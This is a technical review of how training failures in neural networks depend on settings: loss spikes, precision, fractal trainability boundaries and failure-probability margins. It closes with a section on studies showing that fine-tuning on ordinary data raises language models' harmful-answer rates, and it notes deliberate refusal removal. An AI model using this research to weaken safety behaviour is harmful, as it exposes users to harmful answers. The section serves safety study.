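This rule needs a test on new runs, because Zhang and colleagues set its thresholds using the same runs it classifies, and each of those runs had only one of the two problems. The thresholds also depend on when the logit is measured. Wortsman and colleagues had found a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000 for high learning rates, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their lower value to measuring earlier in a shorter run.

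Logits probably contribute to the failures on noisy data despite the lower threshold. When Zhang and colleagues added query-key normalisation to the 540-million-parameter model, none of the runs diverged, even at 70% noise. Cleaning the data was still better, because noise worsened the loss on clean tokens even in stable runs.

### Which interactions the design can reveal

Zhang and colleagues' study has the main elements of factor mapping, although they did not call it that. They varied input factors, stated a definition of failure, and counted the failures at each setting. With 20 seeds per setting, they estimated the failure probability directly at each point, whereas Monte Carlo filtering reconstructs it from scattered runs. However, they chose the points by hand and usually changed one or two factors at a time, so many combinations have no runs.

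| Pair of factors | Can the design show an interaction? |
|---|---|
| Noise share and depth | Yes, at one width |
| Noise share and width | Yes, at 10 layers |
| Noise share and query-key normalisation | Yes, at 540 million parameters |
| Depth and width | Only partly, because few combinations have runs |
| Noise share and size of the noise vocabulary | No, they varied the vocabulary only at 55% noise |
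| Noise share and learning rate | No, all runs at high rates used clean text |

The clearest interaction is between noise and normalisation. Noise determines whether the model diverges when normalisation is off, but has no effect on divergence when it is on. A team that always used normalisation and varied only the noise would have concluded that noise does not harm stability.

The most important gap is how noise and learning rate interact. On clean text, none of the 20 seeds diverged at a learning rate of 0.03, and the noisy runs used only about 60% of that rate. Since both factors raise the attention logits, a run at 0.03 with 20% noise might diverge even though neither setting is dangerous alone. Testing every pair of five learning rates and five noise shares with 20 seeds each would take 500 runs. Running 500 random combinations with one seed each would give a better map of where training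 diverges, using the same compute.

The noisy runs also all used the same batch size, weight decay and Adam settings, so the study cannot show whether changing any of these would affect how harmful the noise is.

### Numerical precision and late failures

Some failures appear only after a long period of healthy training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) calls them "time-bomb spikes" and traces them to rounding in the output layer. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which makes the output logits drift together in one direction. The drift is harmless in exact arithmetic because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

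Training usually uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024. Suppose two tokens have logits of −1 and 1, which makes one of them 7.4 times as likely as the other. If both logits drift up by 1,000, they become 999 and 1,001. Both round to 1,000, so the tokens now look equally likely.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters at a peak learning rate of 0.1 on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. They ran each setting with five seeds. Runs that both stored and computed the output layer in bfloat16 failed first. Runs that stored it in 32 bits but computed it in bfloat16 failed later, and runs that used 32 bits throughout did not fail.

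Precision and run length therefore interact, and all three versions would have passed a short test. In preliminary experiments, smaller batches also made the failure happen earlier, and weight decay delayed it. Using momentum instead of Adam for the output layer alone prevented the failure, as did penalizing large output logits.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Su, Kwun and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 1,000 language models trained to study number formats coarser than bfloat16. These formats use 6 or 8 bits per number, plus one shared scale for each block of 32 numbers. All the bfloat16 runs converged, but some runs in the coarser formats diverged and did not recover, mostly those with larger models and longer training.

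A follow-up experiment varied both precision and learning rate in a simpler network trained on artificial data. Every format was stable at learning rates up to 0.0001. At 0.0005, two 32-bit runs and six 8-bit runs were unstable. At 0.001, every format had unstable runs. Lower precision appears to reduce the learning rate at which instability begins, so its effect is easiest to see near that rate.

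A group of chemistry models seems at first to contradict the role of precision. Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, trained transformers called MIST to fill in hidden parts of molecules written as text. Some runs had a sudden jump in loss from which they never recovered. The team varied one suspect at a time:

| Change | Effect on the jumps |
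|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 layers | No jumps |
| Much lower learning rate | Prevented them, but worsened the final loss |
| Lower $\beta_2$ (Adam-style averaging of squared gradients) | Helped stabilise training |
| More weight decay | Delayed them |
| Smaller batches | Brought them forward |
| 32-bit instead of mixed 16-bit precision | None |
| Different hardware, tokeniser or data order | Jumps still occurred |

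The two studies probably describe different failures. Wadell and colleagues link theirs to deteriorating weight matrices in the middle layers, while the rounding problem is in the output layer. The sweeps by Wadell and colleagues also cannot rule out interactions between settings. If a high $\beta_2$ was enough to cause a jump by itself, switching to 32 bits would not have helped, even if precision mattered at a lower $\beta_2$.

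### Spikes in full-scale runs

Large runs provide a check on these experiments, but their engineers rewind training as soon as the loss misbehaves. Most logs therefore contain spikes and interventions instead of completed divergences. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published such a record for a 70-billion-parameter model in *K2-V2* (2025). For the loss $y_t$ at step $t$, they compute

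$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t},$$

where $m_t$ is the median loss over the preceding 1% of training and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from that moving median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A step with $z_t$ above 5 is a spike. With normal fluctuations, chance would produce less than one such step in the run's 1.25 million.

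The team rewound the run only for wide spikes. Their monitor triggered only when every loss in a window of steps exceeded one threshold and at least one exceeded a higher one. The vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training.

The learning rate could plausibly explain the timing. It followed a cosine schedule and had fallen by about a third at the 40% mark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the team's next six models, gives some support. Five of the six kept a constant peak rate throughout pretraining, and 43% to 67% of their spikes came in the first 40% of a run or phase. An even spread would give 40%. The sixth, which used a cosine schedule, had 91% of its spikes in that period. But it was also the smallest model and had a different tokeniser, so the schedule may not be the only reason.

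Spike rates in the same six models do not vary consistently with any one setting. The table includes only spikes in the final training history, not those in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

| Model | Layers | Peak learning rate | Spikes per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 28 | 0.0008 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 36 | 0.0004 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 36 | 0.0003 | 37 | 3.9 |
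| 32B | 64 | 0.00015 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 48 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 375B (mixture of experts) | 61 | 0.00014 | 34 | 8.9 |

The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches in the same order, but the 7B model spiked four times as often, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The 7B model had twice the learning rate and about half the layers. One run per model is not enough to separate the effects of learning rate, depth and seed.

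Individual spikes also seem to depend on the combination of data and weights. Near step 199,555, the loss of the 375B model jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. When they went back to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without spiking. Chen and colleagues likewise found that skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the next ones.

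Changing settings during a run can also cause spikes. In *COPUS* (2026), a system that adjusts the batch size during training, spikes appeared when the batch size and learning rate rose together, because Adam's average of squared gradients lagged behind. The spikes subsided within a few steps. Some large runs have almost no spikes. The sparse model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) had only one in its entire pretraining.

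### One run under several definitions of failure

These studies count different events, so their failure rates are not directly comparable. For example, one spike in the 375B model lasted a single step and raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07. Its $z$ was about 15, well above the K2 threshold, but it was far from a divergence by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

A much worse excursion in the same model took the loss from 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. It would not have counted as a divergence either, because the discarded stretch ended 433 steps after the excursion began and the definition requires 600. Analysts who apply a divergence rule to production logs should therefore treat a rollback as a failure, or at least as an unknown outcome.

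A run can also fail without its loss rising. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports results for eight seeds of a small language model trained with an ordinary recipe, including a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Five seeds reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The losses of these three were 0.09, 0.21 and 0.70 nats higher than the worst of the other five. Zhang and colleagues' rule would count a run that levels off too high as stable, because it compares each run only with its own best loss. Some seeds in their clean runs may therefore have trained worse than others, even though none diverged.

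*Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simpler rule that counts a run as divergent if its final loss exceeds 6. This rule would miss all three bad seeds, which had losses between 3.1 and 3.7, and any run that diverged but recovered before the end. It is convenient for old logs that contain only final losses, but it detects only the most severe failures.

### From small models to large ones

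The direction of a setting's effect seems to carry over between models better than the position of the boundary between stable and unstable training. Greater depth made training less stable or more sensitive in the experiments of Wortsman, Zhang and Wadell and their colleagues, although their data and objectives differed. But the 64-layer model in *K2-Horizon* was one of the more stable ones. The team had lowered the learning rate roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of active parameters, which may have offset the effect of depth.

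The boundary can move a long way. A map based on Su and colleagues' smallest and shortest runs would have missed most of the failures in low-precision formats. In *MSign* (2026), four models collapsed near steps 30,000 (about 5 million parameters), 50,000 (about 40 million), 2,000 (about 1 billion) and 3,000 (about 3 billion). A 5,000-step test would have caught the failures in the two larger models and missed those in the two smaller ones. The models had different architectures, so size may not be the cause.

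Training length can change which models appear sensitive to the learning rate. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports 642 runs with models of 5 million to 221 million parameters. These models, especially the smaller ones, were more sensitive to the learning rate than those of Wortsman and colleagues. The paper's suggested explanation is that Wortsman and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which gave small models enough time to converge at a wide range of learning rates. The 642 runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so smaller models trained on less data.

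Measuring a warning sign at several model sizes and extrapolating it is more promising than copying a boundary from one size to another. Wortsman and colleagues did this with the largest attention logit, which rises gradually as a model approaches failure. However, this method can predict only the type of failure linked to that logit. Query-key normalisation kept attention logits under control in all of Chen and colleagues' runs, but they still saw failures in the output layer.

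Many of the small experiments also used settings that a production team would avoid. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their high learning rates may limit how well their findings transfer. The same concern applies to Zhang and colleagues' noise experiments. In their widest models, adjusting for width reduces the nominal rate of 0.0185 to about 0.0012 for the large matrices, which is still about four times the rate of the equally wide 7B model in *K2-Horizon*. Zhang and colleagues' models also lacked query-key normalisation, so a modern run may tolerate far more noise than their results suggest. Repeating the experiments with a few noise shares at an ordinary learning rate, in two model sizes and with and without normalisation, would test this.

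## Can the boundary of a failure region be located exactly?

In the gradient-descent example, the boundary between converging and diverging runs is the line $\eta\lambda = 2$, which stays a plain line at any magnification. Neural networks have no such formula, and in small networks, magnifying the boundary has always shown more detail. An analyst can still measure how often runs fail near the boundary, which is usually enough to choose a setting.

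### Zooming in on a small network

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, used a network with 272 weights and one hidden layer of 16 units. Each of its two layers of weights had its own learning rate. He trained the network at every point on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of the two rates, usually for 500 steps, with the same starting weights and random data for every run. He then repeatedly doubled the magnification at the boundary between converging and diverging runs, training a new grid each time. After about 50 doublings he reached the limits of 64-bit arithmetic, and the boundary had shown fine structure over more than ten orders of magnitude.

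The result held in all six set-ups he tried, including one that trained on small random batches and one that varied the average initial weight instead of a second learning rate. However, he chose the regions to magnify by hand, and parts of the boundary are not fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is almost zero, only the output layer learns, so training is ordinary linear regression, which has a simple boundary.

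### What a fractal dimension means for a map

The box-counting dimension measures how jagged a boundary is. It is found by covering the picture with square boxes of side $\varepsilon$ and counting the boxes $N(\varepsilon)$ that contain part of the boundary. If $N(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ as the boxes shrink, the dimension is $d$. Halving the side doubles the count for a smooth curve, so $d = 1$, and quadruples it for a filled area, so $d = 2$. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) reports that Sohl-Dickstein's estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, with 1.55 for training on small batches.

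The dimension $d$ also determines how much it helps to know the settings more precisely. If the analyst knows them only to within $\varepsilon$, the outcome is uncertain in the boxes that contain part of the boundary. The total area of these boxes is $N(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2$, which shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2-d}$.

| Dimension | Growth in box count when the side halves | Extra precision that halves the uncertain area |
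|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth curve) | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.17 | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.55 | 2.9 times | 4.7 times |
| 1.98 | 3.9 times | about $10^{15}$ times |

At 1.17, a finer grid is nearly as useful as it would be for a smooth curve. At 1.98, it is useless in practice.

### Why repeated steps can produce fractals

The Mandelbrot set contains the complex numbers $c$ for which $z$ stays bounded when it starts at $0$ and is repeatedly replaced with $z^2 + c$. For all other values of $c$, $z$ grows without limit, and the boundary between the two regions is fractal. Gradient descent also repeats one calculation, the weight update, and a learning-rate map shows for which learning rates $\eta$ the weights stay bounded.

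Repetition alone is not enough, since gradient descent on a parabola also repeats a step. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, identify folding as the other requirement. They study a network with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, trained so that their product equals a target $y$. For the loss $\tfrac12(uv-y)^2$, an exact formula gives the upper limit on learning rates that converge. If $y = 1$ and both weights start at 2, the limit is 2/3. At exactly that rate, both weights alternate between 2 and −2 forever.

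Adding a penalty on large weights, which people normally use to make training more stable, makes the boundary fractal. One step of gradient descent stretches a region around the boundary and folds it so that it covers itself three times. A step takes boundary points to boundary points, so each of the three layers contains a distorted copy of the whole boundary. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on. Liang and Montúfar prove this self-similarity and estimate the boundary's dimension at 1.249. Their map plots starting weights rather than learning rates, so it shows sensitivity to the random seed more directly than sensitivity to the settings.

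Even a single weight is enough. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added ripples to a parabola:

$$f(x) = x^2 + a\cos(2\pi x/\ell).$$

Without the ripples, the only boundary is at a learning rate of 1. With $a = 0.2$ and $\ell = 0.1$, tests at up to four billion learning rates between 0 and 1.5 gave the boundary a dimension of 0.996. On a line, a single point has dimension 0 and a whole interval has dimension 1. The boundary became fractal at about $a/\ell^2 = 1/(2\pi^2)$, or 0.05, where the ripples become steep enough for the loss to curve downwards in places. The gradient then changes a lot over a short distance, so two runs with slightly different learning rates soon take very different steps.

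Multiplying the parabola by the ripples, instead of adding them, lowered the dimension to 0.837 but spread the boundary points over a wider range of learning rates. Liu concludes that the dimension alone does not measure the risk, since a team is unlikely to choose a learning rate in a very narrow band, however intricate the band is.

### A small transformer

Torkamandi repeated the experiment on a transformer with 95,973 weights, trained with Adam to predict the next character in Shakespeare. One axis of the grid was the learning rate of the attention layers and the other was the learning rate of everything else. Every run used the same initial weights and data. The boundary's dimension was between 1.96 and 1.98 in one part, about 1.82 in a second and between 1.54 and 1.58 in a third.

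A run counted as converged only if its recent losses averaged below 0.4, had fallen by at least 0.1 and varied little, so the failures include models that merely learned badly. A picture with randomly coloured pixels would also have a dimension close to 2, which makes a value of 1.98 hard to distinguish from noise. Either case is equally bad for a team using the map, because the learning rates in that region barely predict how a particular run will end.

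### Do large runs behave the same way?

Nobody has drawn such a picture for a large language model, and a single image of Sohl-Dickstein's size would take 17 million training runs. Farid gives coarser evidence from a one-block transformer, trained on the full dataset at 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, with three seeds. With one seed, training diverged at every rate from 2.04 upwards. With the other two, it switched back and forth between converging and diverging as the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.5, and in one case it diverged at 1.68 but worked at 2.47. Fifty-six learning rates are too few to tell whether the boundary is fractal, but the results show that the unreliable band can be wide enough to matter.

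Random batches did not blur the fine detail of the boundary, which surprised Sohl-Dickstein. A likely explanation is that every run on the grid drew the same batches in the same order, so the outcome was still a fixed function of the settings. In ordinary practice, the draws differ between runs. Zhang and colleagues show four runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 15% noise in its data, identical except for the seed. Two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one trained smoothly. Because each seed has its own boundary, a map of runs with different seeds has no single boundary to magnify.

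Fixing the seed does not fully solve this either, since training amplifies differences too small to control. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained an image network, copied it, changed the copy's weights very slightly, and continued training both on identical batches. They then measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, or barrier, means the two networks ended up in separate valleys of the loss.

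Changing a single weight at initialisation was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had a much smaller effect 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point it took a change of about 10% of the initial weight scale to produce a barrier. A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network each reduced the sensitivity at initialisation, but even together they did not remove it. The distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially, whereas in textbook chaos it would. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) does describe exponential separation early in the training of small networks, but only at certain learning rates.

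Language models can also be sensitive to small weight changes later in training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps. A weight change of size $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 altered 36% of the model's top predictions 200 steps later but barely affected the validation loss. From step 4,000, the same change had little effect. The learning rate at the time of the change predicted most of this difference, so the falling learning rate may largely explain the later stability. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, only 2.3% of top predictions changed.

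In both studies, the altered runs still trained successfully but reached a different solution, so this sensitivity is not evidence that a healthy setting is close to diverging. It matters for a failure map only at settings where training could either succeed or fail.

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that the boundary can be even harder to locate than a jagged line. In an image network, flipping the last binary digit of a starting weight changed which neurons shut down during training in 48% of cases, though pairs of nearly identical starts led to different predictions on only about 3% of inputs. In a four-weight network they built, where training can diverge, specifying the starting weights almost 10,000 times more precisely only halves the chance of wrongly predicting where training ends. At lower learning rates,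 the outcomes became reproducible.

### Replacing the line with a probability

For most networks, the boundary of a failure region can't be located exactly, at least where it is fractal or depends on the seed. A yes/no map works well far from the boundary, but close to it, whether one run fails is a poor predictor of whether the next will.

A failure probability can be estimated even where the boundary cannot be located exactly. Suppose a team trains 100 networks at random points in a small square of settings, each with a new seed, and 30 fail. The estimated failure probability for that square is 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. That error depends only on the number of runs and the share that fail, so it is the same whether the boundary inside the square is a straight line or a fractal. Boxes and trees also remain usable, because they give the share of failures in a region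 and do not need to trace its edge.

Repeating one exact setting with different seeds gives the probability of failure at that setting. Varying the settings slightly along with the seed gives the average probability over the neighbourhood, which is the better choice if the final run may differ a little from the plan. Varying the settings with one fixed seed is the least useful option because the result may hold only for that seed.

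With 20 seeds per setting, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the estimates are rough. Suppose 3 of 20 runs fail, so the observed share is $\hat p = 0.15$. The usual interval, $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1% to 31%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\%}.$$

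With $n = 20$, the interval for the setting's failure rate runs from 5% to 36%. If 15 of 100 runs fail, the interval narrows to between 9% and 23%.

### Choosing a safety margin

The team first decides what failure probability it can accept, say 5%. It then tests several settings on the way to the boundary, including the one it hopes to use. The made-up example below has 20 seeds at each learning rate. The last column shows the failure probability from a logistic regression of failure on the logarithm of the learning rate, fitted to all 100 runs.

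| Learning rate | Failures | 95% Wilson interval | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% | 0.04% |
| 0.002 | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% | 0.7% |
| 0.004 | 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% | 11% |
| 0.008 | 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% | 67% |
| 0.016 | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | 97% |

The highest rate without a failure is 0.002, but 20 clean runs are still consistent with a failure probability of up to 14%. Only this upper limit matters for a margin, and after $n$ clean runs it is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Lowering it to 5% therefore takes 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The fitted curve gives a tighter upper limit at 0.002, roughly 4%, because it also uses the failures at higher rates. The team could therefore choose 0.002, which is half the lowest rate at which it saw a failure.

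That 4% assumes that the probability rises smoothly along a logistic curve. Farid's alternating outcomes are a reason not to rely too much on this assumption, so some of the remaining runs are worth doing at 0.002 itself. They are also a reason to measure the margin down from the lowest rate that failed rather than from the highest rate that worked.

The best learning rates tend to be close to the unstable ones, as both Sohl-Dickstein and Ly and Gong point out, so a wider margin tends to slow learning. In the example, lowering the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.002 reduces the fitted failure probability by about 10 percentage points. If a failure wastes the whole run, this saves about 10% of a run's compute on average, so the lower rate is worth using if it slows learning by less than that. A team that can rewind to a checkpoint loses much less in a failure, so it can work closer to the boundary.

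These figures are for the model the team tested. If the planned run is larger or longer, the team can build the same table at two or three smaller sizes, see how far the 5% point moves from one size to the next, and widen the margin by at least that much.

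## Which fine-tuning settings weaken a model's safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning can make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, even when every measure in the training log looks good. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 everyday instructions and answers, and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, on the rest for one epoch (a single pass through the data). At the recommended settings, the share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

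In the cases below, fine-tuning on ordinary data accidentally weakens a model's safety behaviour. Safety behaviour can also weaken when people deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, or when narrowly harmful data cause emergent misalignment.

### Turning answers into a pass or a fail

To score a model, researchers give it a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. A simpler method, keyword matching, counts an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. One Alpaca-trained model had a harmful-answer rate of 16.1% on the 330 requests scored by GPT-4, but 5.2% on the 520 requests of the AdvBench benchmark scored by keyword matching. Because both the requests and the scoring changed, either could explain the difference.

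Benchmarks can disagree by much more. In *SafeTune* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on medical data refused 80% of the requests in one benchmark and 22% in another. A model can also answer a harmful request harmlessly. In one test from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), two models answered a request for insults. One answer scored 0.90 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other, which was harmless, scored 0.04. The benchmark counted both as failures to refuse.

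All of these methods give a rate, which becomes a pass or a fail only once the analyst chooses a limit.

### A map with eight cells

Qi and colleagues also repeated the Alpaca run at two learning rates and four batch sizes. The table shows the harmful-answer rate in each case.

| Learning rate | Batch 16 | Batch 32 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
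| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

These eight runs were not intended as factor mapping, but they work as a very small failure map. If the limit on the harmful-answer rate is 30%, all four runs at the higher learning rate fail and all four at the lower learning rate pass, so batch size seems irrelevant. At a limit of 20%, the two small-batch runs at the lower learning rate fail too. At 35%, only the two small-batch runs at the higher learning rate fail. The next table breaks down the variance of the pass/fail label at each limit, and of the harmful-answer rate itself.

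| Output | Failing cells | Learning rate alone | Batch size alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails above 20% | 6 of 8 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fails above 30% | 4 of 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fails above 35% | 2 of 8 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Harmful-answer rate | – | 80% | 18% | 2% |

The last row best describes these eight runs, because no single run dominates the rate. The two settings have nearly separate effects on the rate, and the large interactions in the other rows come from applying a single threshold to it. A team with a real limit, such as one set by a release policy, still needs the row for that limit.

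Two of the labels also depend on only a few answers. The run at 20.6% gave 68 harmful answers out of 330 and would meet the 20% limit with two fewer. Three more harmful answers would put the 34.2% run above 35%.

Eight cells cannot support a general claim about learning rate or batch size. They cover one model and one dataset, with one figure per cell and no spread across seeds. Batch size also determined the number of weight updates, because every run lasted one epoch. The model got about 3,100 updates at batch size 16 and about 390 at 128, so either the smaller batches or the extra updates could have weakened its safety behaviour.

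### How much the seed matters

In June 2025, Fraser and colleagues reported measurements of the spread that the grid lacks. They tested 150 checkpoints from two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench. One hundred of the checkpoints came from training both models on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset written by Databricks employees, with five seeds for each combination and a checkpoint after each of five epochs. The other 50 came from a control experiment described below.

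The harmful-answer rate rose above the original model's in every combination, but the size of the increase was less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of that spread comes from the test, because the models generated their answers with some randomness. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned model five times, its scores varied more than the original model's.

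With a limit of 75%, identical settings would therefore pass on one seed and fail on another. In the 2023 grid, the harmful-answer rates for the four batch sizes at the lower learning rate differ by less than 8 points, which seeds alone might explain. The gaps between the two learning rates are 16 to 23 points, which is harder to attribute to seeds. Comparing the seed spread with the 2023 grid is only a rough check, since the models and benchmarks differ.

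### Three models, seven tasks, two learning rates

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (August 2026) used LoRA to train three models separately on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, coding and translation, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate caused a substantially larger loss of safety in all three models and on most tasks.

The starting model mattered too. The table shows each model's harmful-answer rate on one benchmark before training, and its lowest and highest rates across the seven tasks after training at a learning rate of 0.0002. The rates after training are averages over three benchmarks, so subtracting the first column from them would not correctly measure the change.

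| Model | Before training | Lowest after training | Highest after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 14.0% (translation) | 31.0% (school maths) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 15.6% (school maths) | 21.1% (competition maths) |
| Mistral 7B | 65.5% | 67.5% (translation) | 90.3% (school maths) |

To map failures caused by fine-tuning in these 21 runs, an analyst should set the limit on the increase in the rate, which Zhang and colleagues compared between learning rates. With a limit of 50% on the rate itself, every Mistral run fails and no other run does, which would suggest that only the starting model matters. But Mistral was already well over 50% on that one benchmark before fine-tuning. It still did badly when measured by the increase, losing a good deal of safety even at the lower learning rate.

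Earlier research concluded that fine-tuning a model for one task is unlikely to make it harmful by accident. It probably reached this conclusion because it looked mostly at models with strong safety training and at low learning rates, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

The ranking of tasks differs between studies. School maths was the most damaging task for two of the three models above, but the least damaging in *SafeTune*, which covers 16 pairs of model and subject with one seed each. Refusal rates fell by at most 5.6 percentage points after maths training, while the effect of code training ranged from 0.3 points in one model to 64.5 in another. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models became less safe, but neither the subject nor the base model alone predicts by how much.

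Fine-tuning on the same harmless examples can make one model answer more harmful requests and another answer fewer. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, compared 357 models, nearly all of them fine-tuned from six small models on the same 1,000 examples in one of nine languages. The smaller of two Gemma models often answered twice as many harmful requests afterwards. The smallest Qwen model mostly answered fewer, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so training may simply have damaged it. The larger Gemma model, trained in Portuguese, answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, the same model generally became a little more cautious after training in other languages, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

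Results can differ when a service fine-tunes the model on the customer's behalf. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, its harmful-answer rate fell, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

### Step size, data, starting model or forgetting?

The simplest explanation for the loss of safety is that large updates move the weights too far from those of the original model. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss as an optimisation problem and varies the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and the number of batches that contribute to each update. When fine-tuning on Dolly, the best settings cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-answer rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.6%. Across the models tested, larger changes in the weights were associated with higher harmful-answer rates. Adding random noise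 to the weights also destroyed refusals before it did much harm to general ability, which suggests that moving the weights far enough can weaken safety regardless of the training data.

The improvement was much smaller on the harder requests in WildJailbreak, which disguises their harmful intent. There, the rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. A lower learning rate also does not always help. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training meant to make models safer made them easier to misuse, and no learning rate tested from 0.00001 to 0.0002 produced a net gain in safety.

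LoRA limits how the weights can change, so it should protect safety if the distance the weights move is what weakens it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA did protect safety, but less so with more training examples. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its harmful-answer rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, while LoRA left it at 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 71.2% after full training and 44.8% after LoRA. Qi and colleagues had found the opposite, with a rate of 25.2% for LoRA and 16.1% for full training. But they used a batch size of 16 for LoRA and 128 for full training. Full training at a batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, so batch size may explain most of the difference.

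The content of the data also matters. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with 15,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA, the harmful-answer rate was 0%. In the control experiment by Fraser and colleagues, Llama was far less harmful after training on its own answers to the same questions than after training on the original answers. They conclude that new content causes the damage, not the mechanics of training. The experiment does not fully separate the two, because a model already predicts its own answers well, so its gradients are small and its weights probably move less. Measuring how far the weights moved in each case would help to settle the question.

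Another data explanation is that some harmless examples pull the weights in directions that oppose safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to this conflict between gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which 100 such examples raised the harmful-answer rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. When Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 examples with the least conflict, the rate still reached 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. So conflict worsens the damage but is not necessary for it. The difference between 13% and 76% for random examples suggests that the model and the training settings determine how much the choice of data matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filtering for toxic content would not help, since harmless examples pass the filter.

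Fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour even in a model that starts out safe. Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra safety training on 256 examples, which brought its harmful-answer rate down to 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate was 85.7%, higher than that of the model without the extra training. When they used about 10,000 safety examples, the rate still reached 59.6%.

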